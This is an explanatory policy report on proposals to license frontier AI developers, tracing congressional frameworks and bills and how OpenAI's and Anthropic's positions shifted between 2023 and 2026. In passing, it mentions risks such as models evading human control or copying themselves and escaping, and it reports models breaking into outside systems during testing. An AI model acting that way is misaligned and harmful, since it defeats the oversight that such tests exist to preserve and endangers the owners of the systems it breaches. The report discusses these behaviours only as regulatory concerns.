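# Frontier AI licensing proposals and the number of developers

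## What is a frontier AI license?

A frontier AI license is a government permission that a company would legally need to train or release one of the most capable AI models of the day. It is unrelated to the software licenses that companies grant to users. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the US Senate to create an agency to issue such licenses, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework that included a licensing body, according to *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) cites air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as industries where companies already need permission before they start. Its 24 authors include academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and being listed as an author did not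 mean endorsing every claim.

### Models, developers and computing power

An AI model is a program whose behavior comes mostly from training rather than from rules that programmers write. During training, a developer runs large amounts of text, images or other data through the program and adjusts the numbers inside it, called parameters or weights, to improve its outputs. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. A frontier model is a general-purpose foundation model at or near the highest capability of its time. It can lose that status when better models appear.

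A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models. A firm that sells a legal research tool built on another company's model is not a frontier developer, however large it is. A license for frontier models would affect such a firm only indirectly, by changing which models it can buy and how much they cost.

The phrase "near the highest capability" works in conversation but not in a statute, because it has no agreed measure. Anderljung and colleagues instead define frontier models by danger, as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples include a model that lets a non-expert design and make a new biological weapon, and one that evades human control. They admit the drawback that someone must judge how dangerous a model might be before anyone knows whether the rule applies to it. Some of them preferred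 to define frontier models by novelty, for example as any model trained with more compute than those already in use.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Lawmakers have found it the easiest measure to use. The 2023 paper suggested 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros, as a possible threshold and described it as perhaps more than any model had used up to then. California later wrote the same number into law. The statute, reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it counts later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) toward the total.

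A compute threshold is simple and objective, and a company can work out before training whether it will exceed it. A developer that can pay for that much computing can probably pay for a safety review too. But algorithms improve, so the same number of operations yields a more capable model each year, and a fixed threshold exempts increasingly capable models. Anderljung and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold by formula to keep up. That could affect the number of developers, because a lower threshold would also cover companies that spent less on computing and are less likely to be able to afford compliance.

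The scheme also relies on the assumption that frontier models will stay expensive to train. According to the paper, if millions of people could train one, governments might do better to regulate how people use the models and build defenses against dangerous uses.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The 2023 paper calls open release an important public good because it lowers costs and lets academics study large models, but says that frontier models may need tighter handling. A developer can withdraw a model that it serves from its own computers, but not after publishing the weights or losing control of them. When Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted them on several websites within a week. A government could revoke the license of such a model, but copies would remain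 in circulation.

### From disclosure to permission

A license is the strongest of several tools that a government can use to regulate AI developers. In the law review article *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) sort the American proposals into disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. These can be ranked by what each allows the government to refuse.

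The least restrictive requirement is disclosure, a duty to tell the public something. California's law, in the text that AGORA reproduces, requires a frontier developer to publish a report by the day it deploys a new model, with facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Larger developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The state can penalize a developer that publishes nothing or makes a materially false statement about those risks, but it cannot refuse the release, and no official has to approve the report first.

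Registration tells the government who is doing what, so that it can watch and respond if something goes wrong. Guha and colleagues liken it to ticking a box. The authorities can turn away an incomplete form and punish a company that operates without registering, but they do not decide whether the activity is a good idea. In practice, the name is a poor guide. Guha and colleagues give the example of pesticide "registration" in the United States, where the Environmental Protection Agency weighs costs and benefits before deciding whether to approve a product. A more reliable test is whether a company that has filed its papers can go ahead if the agency never replies. It can under a true registration rule, but under a license it ordinarily has to wait.

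Mandatory testing and audits come next. A law can require a developer to test its model for particular dangers, or to let an auditor check that the model performs as claimed and meets the rules. The value of an audit depends on who conducts it (the company's own staff, a customer or an independent party) and on whether there is a standard to audit against. New York City required bias audits of AI hiring tools before such standards had settled, and twice delayed enforcement because of the volume of comments and requests for clarification. With this power, a government can reject an inadequate audit and act against a company that fails one. Anderljung and colleagues say it might publish the company's name, fine it or, in very bad cases, bar it from the market. These penalties come after a breach, so unless the law requires a model to pass before release, the model may already be in use when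 someone finds the problem.

If the law makes passing the audit a condition of release, the audit is part of a license. Under licensing, the strictest of these approaches, the activity is unlawful until the government allows it. The regulator can refuse permission, attach conditions to it, or revoke it later. The applicant has to show that its model or practices are good enough, whereas under the less strict approaches the government has to show that they are not.

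The ladder ranks formal powers, not the burden on developers. Guha and colleagues observe that a disclosure rule works like a license, or even a ban, when complying is so expensive that only a few organizations can do it. A license that is cheap to obtain might not stop anyone.

### Before training or before release

A government that licenses frontier AI must choose when a company needs the license. A developer needs a deployment license before it releases a trained model widely. Drug regulation works this way, since a firm may develop a compound but cannot sell it as a drug until it has gone through proper testing. In the scheme of Anderljung and colleagues, the developer would get and keep the license by showing that it complies with a set of safety standards.

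The proposed standards suggest what a regulator would check. The developer would test the finished model for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably the model does what its user or developer intends. Outside experts would also examine it. The results would determine the terms of release. A model with no sign of severe risk would face no extra restrictions. A model that is dangerous only in some uses might be released with identity checks on customers and limits on fine-tuning. A model whose severe risks the developer could not reduce with enough confidence would not be released. After release, the developer would repeat a lighter assessment at intervals, perhaps every three months, because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model than its developer expected.

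A development license applies earlier, before training. There is no model to test at that point, so the regulator would check whether the company has good enough security to prevent theft of the model, keeps a register of safety incidents, and has assessed the risks of the planned training run.

The paper argues that a deployment license might not suffice because someone can steal or leak a model before its release, when a check at release would come too late. The line between development and deployment is also blurry in practice, since companies use their models internally and give them to paid testers well before launch. Some models may never go on sale at all; a company could use one to invent things and sell the inventions instead. A development license would also give the regulator advance notice of new models. Control at the development stage has precedents, though fewer than control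 at deployment. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, assess their security and submit to inspections.

A regulator must decide on a development license before the model is trained, but the paper acknowledges that no rigorous method existed for predicting whether a planned model would be dangerous. It therefore relies on measures like training compute, and says that any definition would probably include some harmless models. The two licenses also carry different risks for a new company. If the regulator refuses a deployment license, the company has already paid for the training run, whereas refusing a development license saves the company that money but leaves it without a model.

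Anderljung and colleagues did not ask for either license right away. They thought licensing made sense only for the riskiest AI activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker tools look inadequate. The models of 2023 did not appear to them to have capabilities that posed severe risks, as they defined them, so a license could have burdened developers out of proportion to the danger. The tests were also immature, and they worried that early rules would lock in poor standards. They asked that a development license not weigh too heavily on new entrants, and suggested subsidies to help smaller organizations comply. Their conclusion applied to the models of 2023 and could be different for later models if the evidence of large-scale risk is good enough.

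### The company or the model

The 2023 paper mentions only in a footnote that a government could license either the activity or the entity that carries it out. That choice may affect the number of developers as much as the timing does.

A license for AI companies would mostly be a burden at the start, like the license a bank needs to operate in the European Union. Once licensed, the bank does not go back to the regulator for each new loan. If each AI model needed its own license, developers would face the burden again with every new model, as manufacturers do with vaccines. Guha and colleagues describe how a manufacturer that wants to sell a vaccine must send the US Food and Drug Administration extensive information about it, including clinical studies and draft labeling, then wait for a long review and sometimes an inspection.

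Developers update their models frequently, and an update can change how a model behaves or open it to new kinds of attack. Under a model license, the regulator has to decide which updates need fresh approval. Requiring approval for every update would make developers wait to release small fixes, but if no updates need approval, the model in use may differ from the one that passed. A company license mostly avoids this problem, but it gives the regulator a less precise penalty, since revoking it stops everything the company makes.

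### Open to all or limited in number

Governments use licenses for two different purposes, both of which Guha and colleagues mention. One is to set a minimum standard of quality, as with professional licenses. The other is to ration something scarce or limit the amount of an activity, as with pollution. A standards-based license serves the first purpose. Every applicant that meets the requirements gets one, with no limit on the total number. A license meant for rationing can come with a quota, so a qualified applicant may still be refused.

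The license in *Frontier AI Regulation* is standards-based. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework is also standards-based, at least as *Certified Safe* (2024) describes it, with conditions such as risk management and testing before release.

The difference between a license open to everyone who meets a standard and one limited by a quota is less clear in practice. Some agencies grant licenses case by case, as the US Treasury does for transactions that sanctions would otherwise forbid. A regulator with vague standards and wide discretion could keep the number of frontier developers small without a legal quota by deciding that most applicants fall short. Predicting a license's effect on the number of developers therefore requires knowing how precise the standard is and whether a company that is not yet established could meet it.

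### Why the number of developers matters

People who worry about AI disagree over whether it is better to have many frontier developers or few. Speed is worth more to a company with rivals close behind. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that such companies will therefore invest less in safety and security, and that each cut gives the others a reason to cut as well. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) reports that safety researchers also argue that a small number of developers is easier to monitor. On the other side, Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that licensing could centralize power in the companies that hold the licenses, and Stanford HAI warns that it could consolidate market power among a handful of rich firms and hinder useful safety research. Competition also does not always reduce safety, and *How Could AI Eliminate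 Humanity* (2026) notes that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. Formal models do not settle the disagreement, because their results depend on their assumptions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites one in which splitting the industry among more firms shifts resources toward speed, but that model holds total resources fixed.

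A licensing law with a quota sets the maximum number of frontier developers. A standards-based license sets no maximum, so its effect on the number depends on how many companies can meet the standard and still find it worthwhile to train a frontier model. Such a license might reduce the number of developers, or it might only raise the cost of becoming one.

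## What did AI companies ask for in 2023, and what do they ask for now?

On May 16, 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned three witnesses about rules for AI. Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee, and Hawley was its senior Republican. The witnesses were Altman; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the industry. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

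In 2023, Altman and Marcus wanted an agency that would license AI models, while Montgomery wanted rules for how people use them. OpenAI has since moved away from Altman's proposal. It now asks Congress for mandatory safety rules but opposes giving the government the power to approve or block releases.

### Altman's license

Altman's written proposal to the Senate was less strict than his spoken one. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) wrote that the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability. This wording allowed for a registration rule that would not require developers to get permission. In his opening statement at the hearing, he spoke of "licensing and testing" and left out registration.

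Altman went further when senators pressed him. Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license and asked whether AI tools should need one too. Altman said OpenAI had been calling for this, and agreed that the agency should be able to revoke a license. Senator John Kennedy then asked each witness for two or three rules they would impose. Altman's first was a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, revoke licenses and enforce safety standards. He also wanted models to pass tests before deployment, for example on whether they can copy themselves and escape, and to be audited by experts from outside both the company and the agency.

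This proposal combines a development license with a deployment license. Altman's opening statement covered both developing and releasing models. When Hawley asked about a six-month pause in AI development, Altman said what mattered was standards a model would have to meet before training.

Altman meant the license for future models that approach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. When Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that any licensing scheme could cover so broad a technology, he replied that the models of 2023 did not need licensing. Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the law should draw the line, and Altman said that training compute would be the easiest measure, with a threshold that could move as algorithms improved. But he preferred a threshold based on capability, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create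 new biological agents. Like the danger-based definition of Anderljung and colleagues, a capability threshold would require judging a model before it exists.

Altman expected few companies to need the license. He told Senator Cory Booker that many people would develop models, but that the number able to train true frontier models would be small "just because of the resources required." He saw some benefit in the government having fewer companies to watch, though he also wanted consumers to have a choice. When Booker worried about concentration, Altman answered that many businesses were already building products on OpenAI's models. Those businesses are not frontier developers, so their success would not increase the number of companies training frontier models.

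If Altman was right about costs, a license requirement would have done little to reduce the number of frontier developers further. But he gave the senators no figures, and an extra expense may do the most harm to the next entrant in a market that can support only a few companies.

Altman said startups, open-source projects and researchers working at a smaller scale should have a different framework, although they might still need some rules. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the dangers of creating an agency, Altman named two: slowing American industry until China or another country moved ahead, and imposing a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't." Marcus, who like Altman supported a licensing agency, added regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees and the rules mainly keep out small players.

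Altman's answer was to exempt startups below the threshold from licensing. A startup that tried to train a frontier model would cross the threshold and need the same license as OpenAI. The exemption would have protected most small AI companies, but not those that wanted to become frontier developers.

### Regulating uses, or reviewing products like drugs

Montgomery asked Congress for what IBM calls precision regulation, which sets rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the uses that pose the greatest risk to people. The law would clearly define high-risk uses, require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and require impact assessments for the riskiest uses. She thought the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, took a similar approach.

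Graham asked whether the country needed an agency for AI. "I don't think so," Montgomery said, and argued that existing regulators already had authority in their own fields. She allowed that companies should potentially need a license to produce some of these tools, and later agreed with Booker that she could imagine a specialized agency. IBM objected to licensing the technology in general but left room for requiring permission in dangerous cases.

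Two senators found weaknesses in regulating AI by its uses. Christopher Coons said existing regulators lacked resources and many of the powers they would need. Mazie Hirono said the same tool can write a joke or help someone commit election fraud, which makes it hard to sort models by use. Both are good objections to a law that regulates only uses. But such a law would put much of its burden on companies that apply AI to hiring, credit or elections, and a new frontier developer would not need anyone's permission to train a model.

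Marcus thought AI needed a cabinet-level organization because the risks were numerous and the technical knowledge was hard to keep up with. He modeled it on the Food and Drug Administration. Before deploying a system widely, a company would have to make a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the system's benefits outweigh its harms. Outside scientists would review the case. The agency would monitor products after release and could order them withdrawn.

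The number of users would trigger the review. Marcus was worried about companies offering a system to a hundred million people with no outside check, and suggested they could first deploy it to one million or ten million. He had signed an open letter calling for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, but told Hawley that the pause he really wanted was on deployment.

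A threshold based on users would be easier on entrants than one based on training compute. A new company could train a model, find customers and earn revenue before it had to pay for a full review. It would also have evidence from real use to put in its safety case. But the review would come too late to prevent the dangers that led Anderljung and colleagues to consider a development license, such as the theft of an unreleased model. The review might also cover companies other than frontier developers. One of Marcus's examples of a product that needed checking was AutoGPT, which other people had built on OpenAI's technology.

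Hawley and Blumenthal, the two senators who later proposed a licensing body, were wary of agencies that day. Hawley said that industries usually capture them, and suggested letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Marcus replied that a lawsuit can take a decade. Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for twenty years, warned that the companies would "run circles around" a new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

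### The rest of the industry in 2023

Microsoft published its own plan, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, later the same month. It proposed licenses for highly capable foundation models and for the data centers that run them. The company had a stake in both. As Altman told the Senate in writing, Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and provided the supercomputing that OpenAI used to train its models.

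Under a data center license, unlike a model license, the owner of the computers would pay to meet the standard, so a new developer that rents computing would not have to build a secure facility itself. But the developer would have fewer places to rent from, and some licensed owners might be its competitors.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified before Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee in September 2023 and supported their framework, including its licensing of advanced models. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators at the same hearing that uncontrollable general AI was science fiction.

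In comments to the Commerce Department in June 2023, Google opposed creating a "Department of AI." It wanted existing regulators to oversee AI in their own sectors, with technical guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Meta was releasing the weights of its models for anyone to download, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, argued that governments should regulate products, not research and development.

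In July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Blumenthal's subcommittee that new models should have to pass a battery of safety tests before public release. Anthropic did not explicitly ask for a license, but a law requiring those tests would in effect create a deployment license.

Business model could explain the positions of Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia, but not Google's. Microsoft and OpenAI sold access to closed models and supported licenses, while Meta gave its weights away and Nvidia profits when more companies train models. Google was a frontier developer with closed models and its own data centers, so a license should have suited it, but it preferred the regulators that already existed.

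### OpenAI drops the approval requirement

At a 2023 hearing, Altman recommended an agency with the power to withhold government approval for the release of powerful AI models. In May 2025, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring such approval before release would be "disastrous" for the American lead in AI, contradicting his earlier recommendation.

He took the same position in Washington in June 2026. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* reports, citing people familiar with his message, that he urged members of Congress to reject any requirement for federal approval before a launch. He wanted them to spend more on the Commerce Department's AI testing and to hire specialists in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. President Trump had just signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily let the government test their models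 for up to 30 days before release.

OpenAI set out its position the same week in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes mandatory evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, would examine each model and its safeguards and recommend changes. Its role would be "not to approve or block deployments." The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

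The evaluation is a testing duty and not a license, because the company can go ahead without an answer. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that annotated the blueprint clause by clause, concluded that the requirement would bind companies only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It also pointed out that under the blueprint, Congress would override state laws on the same risks, possibly before the federal tests meant to replace them exist.

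Under the blueprint, federal agencies would stop using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognized evaluation. That might matter to a company that sells to the government, but it would not keep a model off the commercial market.

A week later, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei instead argued in an essay that the government should have the legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described this position as far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. In an accompanying framework, Anthropic (2026) listed options for how such a power might work. An agency could act if a developer failed to publish its risk reports, if the outside evaluator was unqualified or lacked proper access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could then fine the developer,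 forbid it to deploy further models until it corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

This is close to a license, but a developer that had published its reports and hired a qualified evaluator would not have to wait for permission, and the agency would have to point to a specific violation. Anthropic also offered lawmakers the option of making the agency go to court for any remedy. The rules would cover only companies that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A new company below both amounts would be exempt even if its model was as capable as those covered.

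### Does OpenAI's September 2026 call include a license?

On September 9, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Congress to enact "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" before adjourning. His post on the company's website, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), does not mention a license for developers or a duty to obtain approval before training or releasing a model. For the details of a federal law, it refers to the June blueprint, under which CAISI cannot block a release.

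Its specific demands are common testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reporting and monitoring for models that act against their developers' intentions. Companies would also have to notify anyone whose systems their models had broken into. The obligations would apply only to the "handful" of well-resourced laboratories with the most capable systems, not to startups and small developers.

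Lehane describes an evaluation gate as an internal procedure that OpenAI adopted for its model Astra, and he does not ask Congress to impose it on anyone. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* nonetheless lists mandatory evaluation "gates" before deployment among the company's demands. Lehane does write that governments should set shared safety bars for when development should slow or stop. A law based on that idea could turn into a development license if an official decided whether a company had met the bar. He does not say who would decide or what would happen to a company that refused to stop.

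The call also endorses a California bill that would require AI auditors to register and another that would designate organizations qualified to assess AI risks. Neither bill would require the developers of AI models to register or be designated.

In September, then, the request changed more in firmness than in content. In August, OpenAI had asked California to add requirements to SB 53, the state's law on frontier models. Fortune (2026) described that request as a break with the assumption that companies always prefer fewer rules. Lehane says OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the California bills and reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

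### Why the position changed

Altman has given a political explanation himself, telling Axios (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*) that after his first testimony he had expected Congress to establish a basic framework for advanced AI, but it never did. He attributed this to the pace of the technology and the difficulty of getting Congress to do anything big. The White House had also changed hands, and the Trump administration generally favored deregulation for fear of stifling innovation and losing the American lead over China, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). By 2025, a company that wanted to stay on good terms with Washington had reason to stop asking for an approval agency.

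Politics explains the 2025 answer better than it explains what came after. In September 2026 the federal reviews were still voluntary, and OpenAI was asking for more regulation than the administration had adopted. OpenAI may have a defensive motive. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thezvi quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who favored testing by a civilian agency because the administration's classified process risked becoming a licensing system in practice. On that view, a law that lets CAISI test models but not block them would protect developers from a less predictable process. thezvi doubts that the missing veto matters much, since a sufficiently alarming result would make the national security agencies act regardless of the statute.

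In 2025, Altman cited competition with China as the reason for his position. But he had already named it in 2023 as one of the two dangers of an agency, in the same hearing where he recommended one. The concern can explain the reversal only if he came to give it more weight, which is plausible because Chinese developers became stronger in those years. By September 2026, though, OpenAI was arguing for international standards even if they slowed the growth of capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with putting competition with China first.

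Business interest is another possible explanation, but it can be made to fit any position. Critics said in 2023 that OpenAI wanted a license to protect itself from competitors, and a company that opposes a license can be accused of protecting its release schedule. The timing gives the second charge some support. Altman told the senators in 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, and he wanted the license to apply to later models. His proposal would not have delayed anything OpenAI was about to sell. In June 2026, an approval requirement would have applied to OpenAI's next product, and the clause that lets a company release when CAISI is late protects that product from delay.

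The demands of September 2026 are open to the first charge again. The Next Web observes that a well-resourced laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's list, so a federal law would cost it little, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). But Lehane asks Congress to exempt companies that are nowhere near the frontier, which weakens the charge in the case of most small firms. As in 2023, the charge is strongest in the case of a new company about to reach the frontier.

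OpenAI's defenders could also say that it never really reversed itself, because its 2023 and 2026 proposals concern different things. The argument has some merit. Two of the three rules that Altman gave Kennedy, safety standards and independent audits, are in the 2026 blueprint, and so is the focus on a few leading companies. The 2023 written testimony included registration as an alternative to licensing, and a mandatory evaluation without a veto is arguably stricter than registration.

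By September 2026, OpenAI was no longer asking for a license, the rule Altman had put first in 2023. He had said it would be needed as models became far more powerful than those of that year, and that condition was now closer to being met. Axios reported that month that Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at its "critical" level of cyber capability, and the Star adds that models from several developers had broken into outside systems during testing. By the argument Altman made to Hirono, the case for a license had become stronger.

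## What did the proposals in Congress require, and what became of them?

Blumenthal and Hawley were both wary of a new agency at the hearing in May 2023, but on September 8 they proposed one. Their framework briefly outlined what a future law should contain, starting with a licensing regime. Other senators and an advocacy group proposed agencies or licenses in the same period, but Congress enacted none of these proposals. In 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill that would require developers to undergo government testing, but not to pass it. They were still asking for a vote on it in September 2026.

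### What the framework required

The text that Senator Blumenthal's office published would have required a license for companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models," such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. A small firm that built face-matching software would have needed a license even though its work was far from the frontier.

The choice of GPT-4 also set a fairly low threshold. A licensing requirement that covered it would probably have applied to models trained with fewer than the 10^26 operations that Anderljung and colleagues suggested, and so to more companies.

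To get a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for managing risks, testing models before deployment, controlling how it collects and handles training data, and reporting adverse incidents. The first three mostly cover work done before release, while incident reporting matters mainly once people are using the model. The developer would also have to register information about its models.

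A company can set up programs like these before it has a finished model, so the license looks more like a bank's than a vaccine maker's. The senators did not ask the oversight body to approve each model's test results, but they did not rule it out, so a bill could have required it.

The framework also includes duties that are not conditions of the license. Developers would have to disclose essential information about a model's training data, accuracy, limitations and safety, and give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate it. The oversight body would run a public database of models and significant incidents. People harmed by an AI system could sue the company. In May, Hawley had preferred such lawsuits to an agency.

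The body could audit "companies seeking licenses." The text does not mention audits of companies that already have licenses, though incident reporting would be hard to enforce without them. The body's staff would also have to follow strong conflict-of-interest rules, to reduce the risk of regulatory capture that Hawley and Marcus had raised at the hearing.

### A license that includes registration

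Accounts of the Blumenthal-Hawley framework differ on whether companies would have to register, get a license, or both. Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), a law firm's summary, describes a duty to register with an oversight body. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) describes a plan to restrict work on models like GPT-4 to companies with licenses. Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*, another law firm's summary, says companies would both register and pursue a license.

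Crowell & Moring's reading fits the text best. Under the heading "Establish a Licensing Regime," the senators first wrote that companies should have to register. In the next sentence they set conditions for licensing, and registering information about models is only one of them. An agency that audits applicants against conditions can presumably reject some for reasons other than an incomplete form, so the proposal counts as licensing under the definitions of Guha and colleagues.

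WIRED's reading is plausible but goes further than the text. The senators never wrote that developing a model without a license would be unlawful, and they did not choose between a development license and a deployment license. Their framework also has no rule about waiting, so it is unclear whether a company could proceed if the agency never replied.

### What a bill would have had to settle

The framework's largest gap was the threshold for requiring a license. It gives GPT-4 as an example but has no measure for deciding whether another model is sophisticated enough to count. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, supported the plan in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* but wrote that any bill would need specific criteria for which systems require a license. The group wanted the oversight body to adjust those criteria as training methods became more efficient. CSET, a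 Georgetown University research center, also wrote that the key elements of a license for AI developers still needed defining.

The framework also sets no fees, no deadline for the oversight body's decision and no procedure for appealing a refusal. These gaps would matter most to a new company, which would have to pay salaries and computing bills with nothing to sell while it waited for a decision. An incumbent could keep selling its existing models in the meantime, if the law allowed it.

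The framework sets no limit on the number of licenses. In that respect it is standards-based, but the senators did not promise a license to every company that met the conditions. A bill could have entitled qualified applicants to a license or let the oversight body decide whether to grant one.

### Other agencies and licenses

Senator Michael Bennet introduced a bill for a Federal Digital Platform Commission on May 18, 2023, two days after Altman's testimony. The bill updated his earlier proposal by extending the definition of a digital platform to companies whose content comes mainly from algorithms. The commission would write rules for platforms and could set stricter ones for those it considered systemically important. The bill did not require AI developers to get a license.

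In July 2023, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed a license for dominant online platforms. Under their Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, a new commission would identify these companies by criteria that include their number of users and the size of their owners. Each would need a license to operate and could lose it for repeated, serious lawbreaking. Because a company would not need the license until it had become dominant, the requirement could hardly have kept a startup from training a model.

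In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework much closer to the scheme of Anderljung and colleagues. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or meant for fields such as bioengineering and cybersecurity. Developers would have to notify the government before training and get a license before release. Licenses would be tiered by risk, so a low-risk model might qualify for open release, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers. The senators listed several possible overseers, including the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency.

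They turned the framework into a bill in December 2024, with Senator Maggie Hassan as a fifth sponsor, and chose a new office in the Commerce Department to conduct the reviews. The bill expired when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

The Center for AI Policy wrote its own model bill in April 2024. According to *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration would regulate AI systems by level of risk, monitor computing hardware and have emergency powers to deal with imminent threats. Developers of systems in the higher risk classes would need permits, including one before training. Violations could bring civil or criminal liability.

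| Proposal | Who needs permission | For what | From whom | Limit on the number of licenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bennet bill (May 2023) | No one | Nothing; platforms follow the commission's rules | New commission writes the rules | Does not apply |
| Warren–Graham bill (July 2023) | Dominant online platforms | Operating the platform | New commission | None |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (September 2023) | Developers of models like GPT-4 or of models for high-risk uses | Text does not specify training or release | New independent oversight body | None stated |
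| Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework (April 2024) | Developers of certain models above 10^26 operations | Release, with notice before training | Existing department or new body | None stated |
| Center for AI Policy model bill (April 2024) | Developers of systems in the higher risk classes | Training and release | New administration | None stated |

None of these plans would have capped the number of licenses, so they could have affected the number of frontier developers only through their conditions or a regulator's discretion.

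### Why the framework never became law

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley never put their proposed license in a bill, so Congress never voted on it. According to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), Blumenthal told a Connecticut news outlet that he hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023. No such proposal had appeared by then.

No single event explains why the framework went no further. To turn it into a bill, the senators would have had to decide everything it left open and then find the votes, which for most bills means 60 in the Senate. Meanwhile, the Senate's main effort on AI was a bipartisan working group led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader. Its 2024 report recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards but did not endorse a licensing agency. Congress has done little even with that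 report, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* likewise describes working groups and committees that produced road maps but did not get bills much further. On this evidence, licensing was one of many AI proposals that stalled, so its failure does not show that most senators opposed it in particular.

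The 2024 elections made a license less likely. Republicans took control of the Senate, so Blumenthal lost his chairmanship. The new president also moved away from his predecessor's emphasis on safety, as FedScoop noted when the two senators tried again.

### Testing without a pass mark

Hawley and Blumenthal tried again on September 29, 2025, with the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate and Blumenthal co-sponsored. It would create a program in the Department of Energy to test AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill drops their earlier proposal's independent oversight body and its coverage of facial recognition and other high-risk uses.

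A developer would have to take part in the program and, on request, give the department whatever it needed to run the tests, which could include the model's weights, code and training data. No one could deploy a covered system without meeting these duties. Violators would face penalties of at least $1 million a day.

The bill's duties begin before release, because its definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to start a training run above the threshold. A company that refused to take part could therefore owe the daily fine while its model was still in training. "Deploy" means giving anyone outside the company access to a model, including through an open-weight release. A company that used a model only internally would not be deploying it but would still have to take part.

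Government testers would attack each model with methods at least as strong as those they expected from real adversaries, and look for signs that it might escape human control or help an enemy build weapons. The developer would receive a formal report on the risks. But the bill sets no standard that a model must pass and does not let the Energy Secretary refuse a release because of the results, so a developer that cooperated fully could apparently release a model that did badly.

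That makes it a testing requirement rather than a license. It could still work like a license in practice, because the bill does not define "participate" or give the department a deadline to finish its tests. If officials decided that a developer had not participated until the tests were complete, a slow test would delay the release just as a slow licensing decision would. The bill has no clause like the one in OpenAI's 2026 blueprint that lets a company release its model when the government is late.

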